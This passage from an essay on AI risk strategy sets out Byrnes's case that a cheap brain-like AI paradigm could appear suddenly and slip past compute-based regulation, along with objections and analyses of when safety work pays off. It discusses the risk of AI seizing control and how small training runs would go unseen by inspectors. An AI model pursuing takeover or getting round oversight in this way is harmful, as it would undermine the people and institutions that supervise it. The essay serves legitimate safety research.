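2. That algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a similar structure throughout, and instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome.
3. It needs little hardware. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a system as capable and as fast as a person, and could even train it from scratch.
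4. It will look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. LLMs became useful early by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did in board games.
5. So once such a system does anything impressive, superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) is only 0 to 30 person-years of research away.

Byrnes thinks this last stretch would take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run covers it. He thinks the new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away.

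The third premise matters most for regulation. Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40% of their theoretical speed, could do this in about two months. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 500 times as many as this training would take. Inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss such a project, and Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could attempt one.

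He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help the people trying to replace them, who can present their research as the safer alternative. That alternative might well be less safe. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that LLMs may be unusually safe because they learn so much about human values from text. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would lack that knowledge.

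### Whether weaker versions would come first

Byrnes doesn't defend his first premise in the essay, and he has since softened his wording. In the interview with Shapira, he says he should never have predicted that LLMs would "plateau", since they can keep improving, as chess engines do, and still lack abilities that people have. He admits that their current abilities would probably have surprised him.

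Readers mostly objected to the later premises. One commenter argued that developers can combine almost any learning method with imitation. They could train an unfinished brain-like system partly on human text, or combine it with an LLM, to get something useful well before the algorithm was complete. Byrnes answered that imitation would hold such a system back, just as a person who asks what an unfamiliar claim means would learn less if something in her brain made her repeat it instead. The commenter seems to have the better case, because the first AlphaGo started by imitating human games, and its successors learned without them.

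The same commenter expected early versions to be much less efficient than a brain, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing power. The first ones would appear in large data centres, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Judging by AlphaGo's successors, the commenter estimated that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human might take 30 to 300 times as much computing power, or about two and a half to four years if computing power grows fourfold a year. This delay assumes that the first version already fills the largest data centres. A team that reached human level with ten chips could rent 3,000 and cover the whole range at once, so the objection to sudden progress depends on Byrnes being wrong about hardware.

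Another reader argued that evolution built the brain in steps, each useful by itself, so partial copies should be useful too. A third replied that a copy of a steam engine may not run until the last part is in place. Nobody knows whether the same is true of a copy of the brain.

Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the algorithm if it is so simple and valuable. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and said that even billions of dollars might not have produced a proof. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, the year after he wrote this. The long wait for a proof supports his point that an important idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but Claude's large part in it counts against his expectation that LLMs will help find the new paradigm only as ordinary tools like search engines do. If AI agents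 find the paradigm, the company with the most agents will probably have it first. Transformer reports that investors are already spending billions on alternatives to LLMs, which makes it less likely that the winning approach will come from a team nobody is watching.

A sudden jump by an unknown team seems unlikely, because it would require nearly all of Byrnes's premises to be true. But even if only some of them are true, a new paradigm could arrive with less warning than LLMs did and make some existing safeguards useless.

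### What to do early and what to leave until later

Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explains how the value of work depends on when people do it. (Existential risks are those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future.) The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. Researchers working far in advance may pick the wrong danger or approach, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. He thought specific research done in 2014 might easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

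Other work gains from an early start. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early prevents more wasted effort. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could lead to a hundred extra hours of work later. Research that requires many consecutive steps also has to start early, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He therefore recommended more effort on direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that.

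Ord's figure of a tenth is much more pessimistic than Christiano's example, in which betting on a design with a 25% chance of being right reduces the value of the work by at most a factor of four. This is partly because Christiano considers only uncertainty about the design, while Ord also allows for the possibility that AI is the wrong thing to worry about. Someone already convinced that AI is dangerous has less reason to wait.

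*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to do more specific research early. Only people working now can prepare for an AGI that arrives soon, while plenty of people will be able to prepare for one that arrives in 50 years. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total work on a problem raises the chance of solving it by about the same amount. On that assumption, an extra year of research raises the chance ten times as much for a problem that will receive 100 researcher-years in total as for one that will receive 1,000.

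He compares AGI within 20 years (*S*, for soon) with AGI 20 to 70 years away (*L*, for later):

value of work on *S* / value of work on *L* = (*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant present work would be to it, and *r* is the total work it will eventually receive. The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. By this estimate, work aimed at an early AGI is roughly three times as valuable as work aimed at a later one, even though the colleagues thought an early AGI much less likely.

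The individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest answers gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt tried a second model, in which present work attracts more work later. The medians in that model gave 0.66, which slightly favours preparing for a later AGI. The two models show that a low probability of early AGI isn't enough reason to ignore it, but they don't settle which case is better to prepare for. His early period runs until 2035, so more than half of it has already passed.

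### Projects that pay off in 20 to 50 years

Since 2015 many people who work on AI risk have come to expect AGI soon, and Benson-Tilsen thinks they now neglect the possibility that it comes later. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that this neglect would occur even if their forecasts were exactly right. Each funder supports the few projects it ranks highest, and if every funder has the same ranking, lower-ranked projects get nothing.

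Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, and a hundred funders who know this make one grant each. Fast projects help only if AGI arrives within ten years, and slow ones only if it arrives later. As in Cotton-Barratt's model, the hundredth grant of a kind does a hundredth as much good as the first. If all the funders choose fast projects, the last grant is worth 0.7/100, or 0.007. A first grant to a slow project would have been worth 0.3, about 43 times as much. The best division is 70 fast grants and 30 slow ones, but funders will reach it only if they look at what the others are doing.

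The neglect is also self-reinforcing, because researchers who expect no money for slow projects don't propose them, and funders then see few good proposals. Benson-Tilsen's favourite slow project is research on increasing human intelligence, in the hope that smarter people could solve alignment. He is certain that nobody will solve it within five years, so slow projects look better to him than to someone more hopeful about current research.

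In a 2026 piece for Forethought, Ord made a milder version of this case. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is a one-in-five chance AI will transform the world before then. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, while specialists in AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late.

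### The case for concentrating on the next few years

The contrary view is that work done now matters most if AGI is close, because few people will have prepared and the risk that AI seizes control is probably higher. Researchers can also study the systems involved and know the people who run the leading companies. If AGI comes in 2045, those systems and people may have changed.

Forethought tests this view by comparing three dates by which AI might do all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date gives people time to build up resources. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight years. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the world that survives is better. Forethought estimates that this world would be 30–50% more valuable if the date were 2035 rather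 than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power.

If preparing for the 2035 case would lower the risk of takeover in that case by one percentage point, preparing for the 2027 case would have to lower the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points to do as much good, before allowing for how likely each date is. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet that standard. Donors probably can't, because new projects take time to hire and train people, so Forethought advises them to plan for dates closer to 2035. The estimates are guesses by two people, who say they might have ranked 2027 first on another day. The difference between researchers and donors is easier to defend, because an expert can start testing current models right away, while a donor with a billion dollars may have to wait years for enough experts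 to hire.
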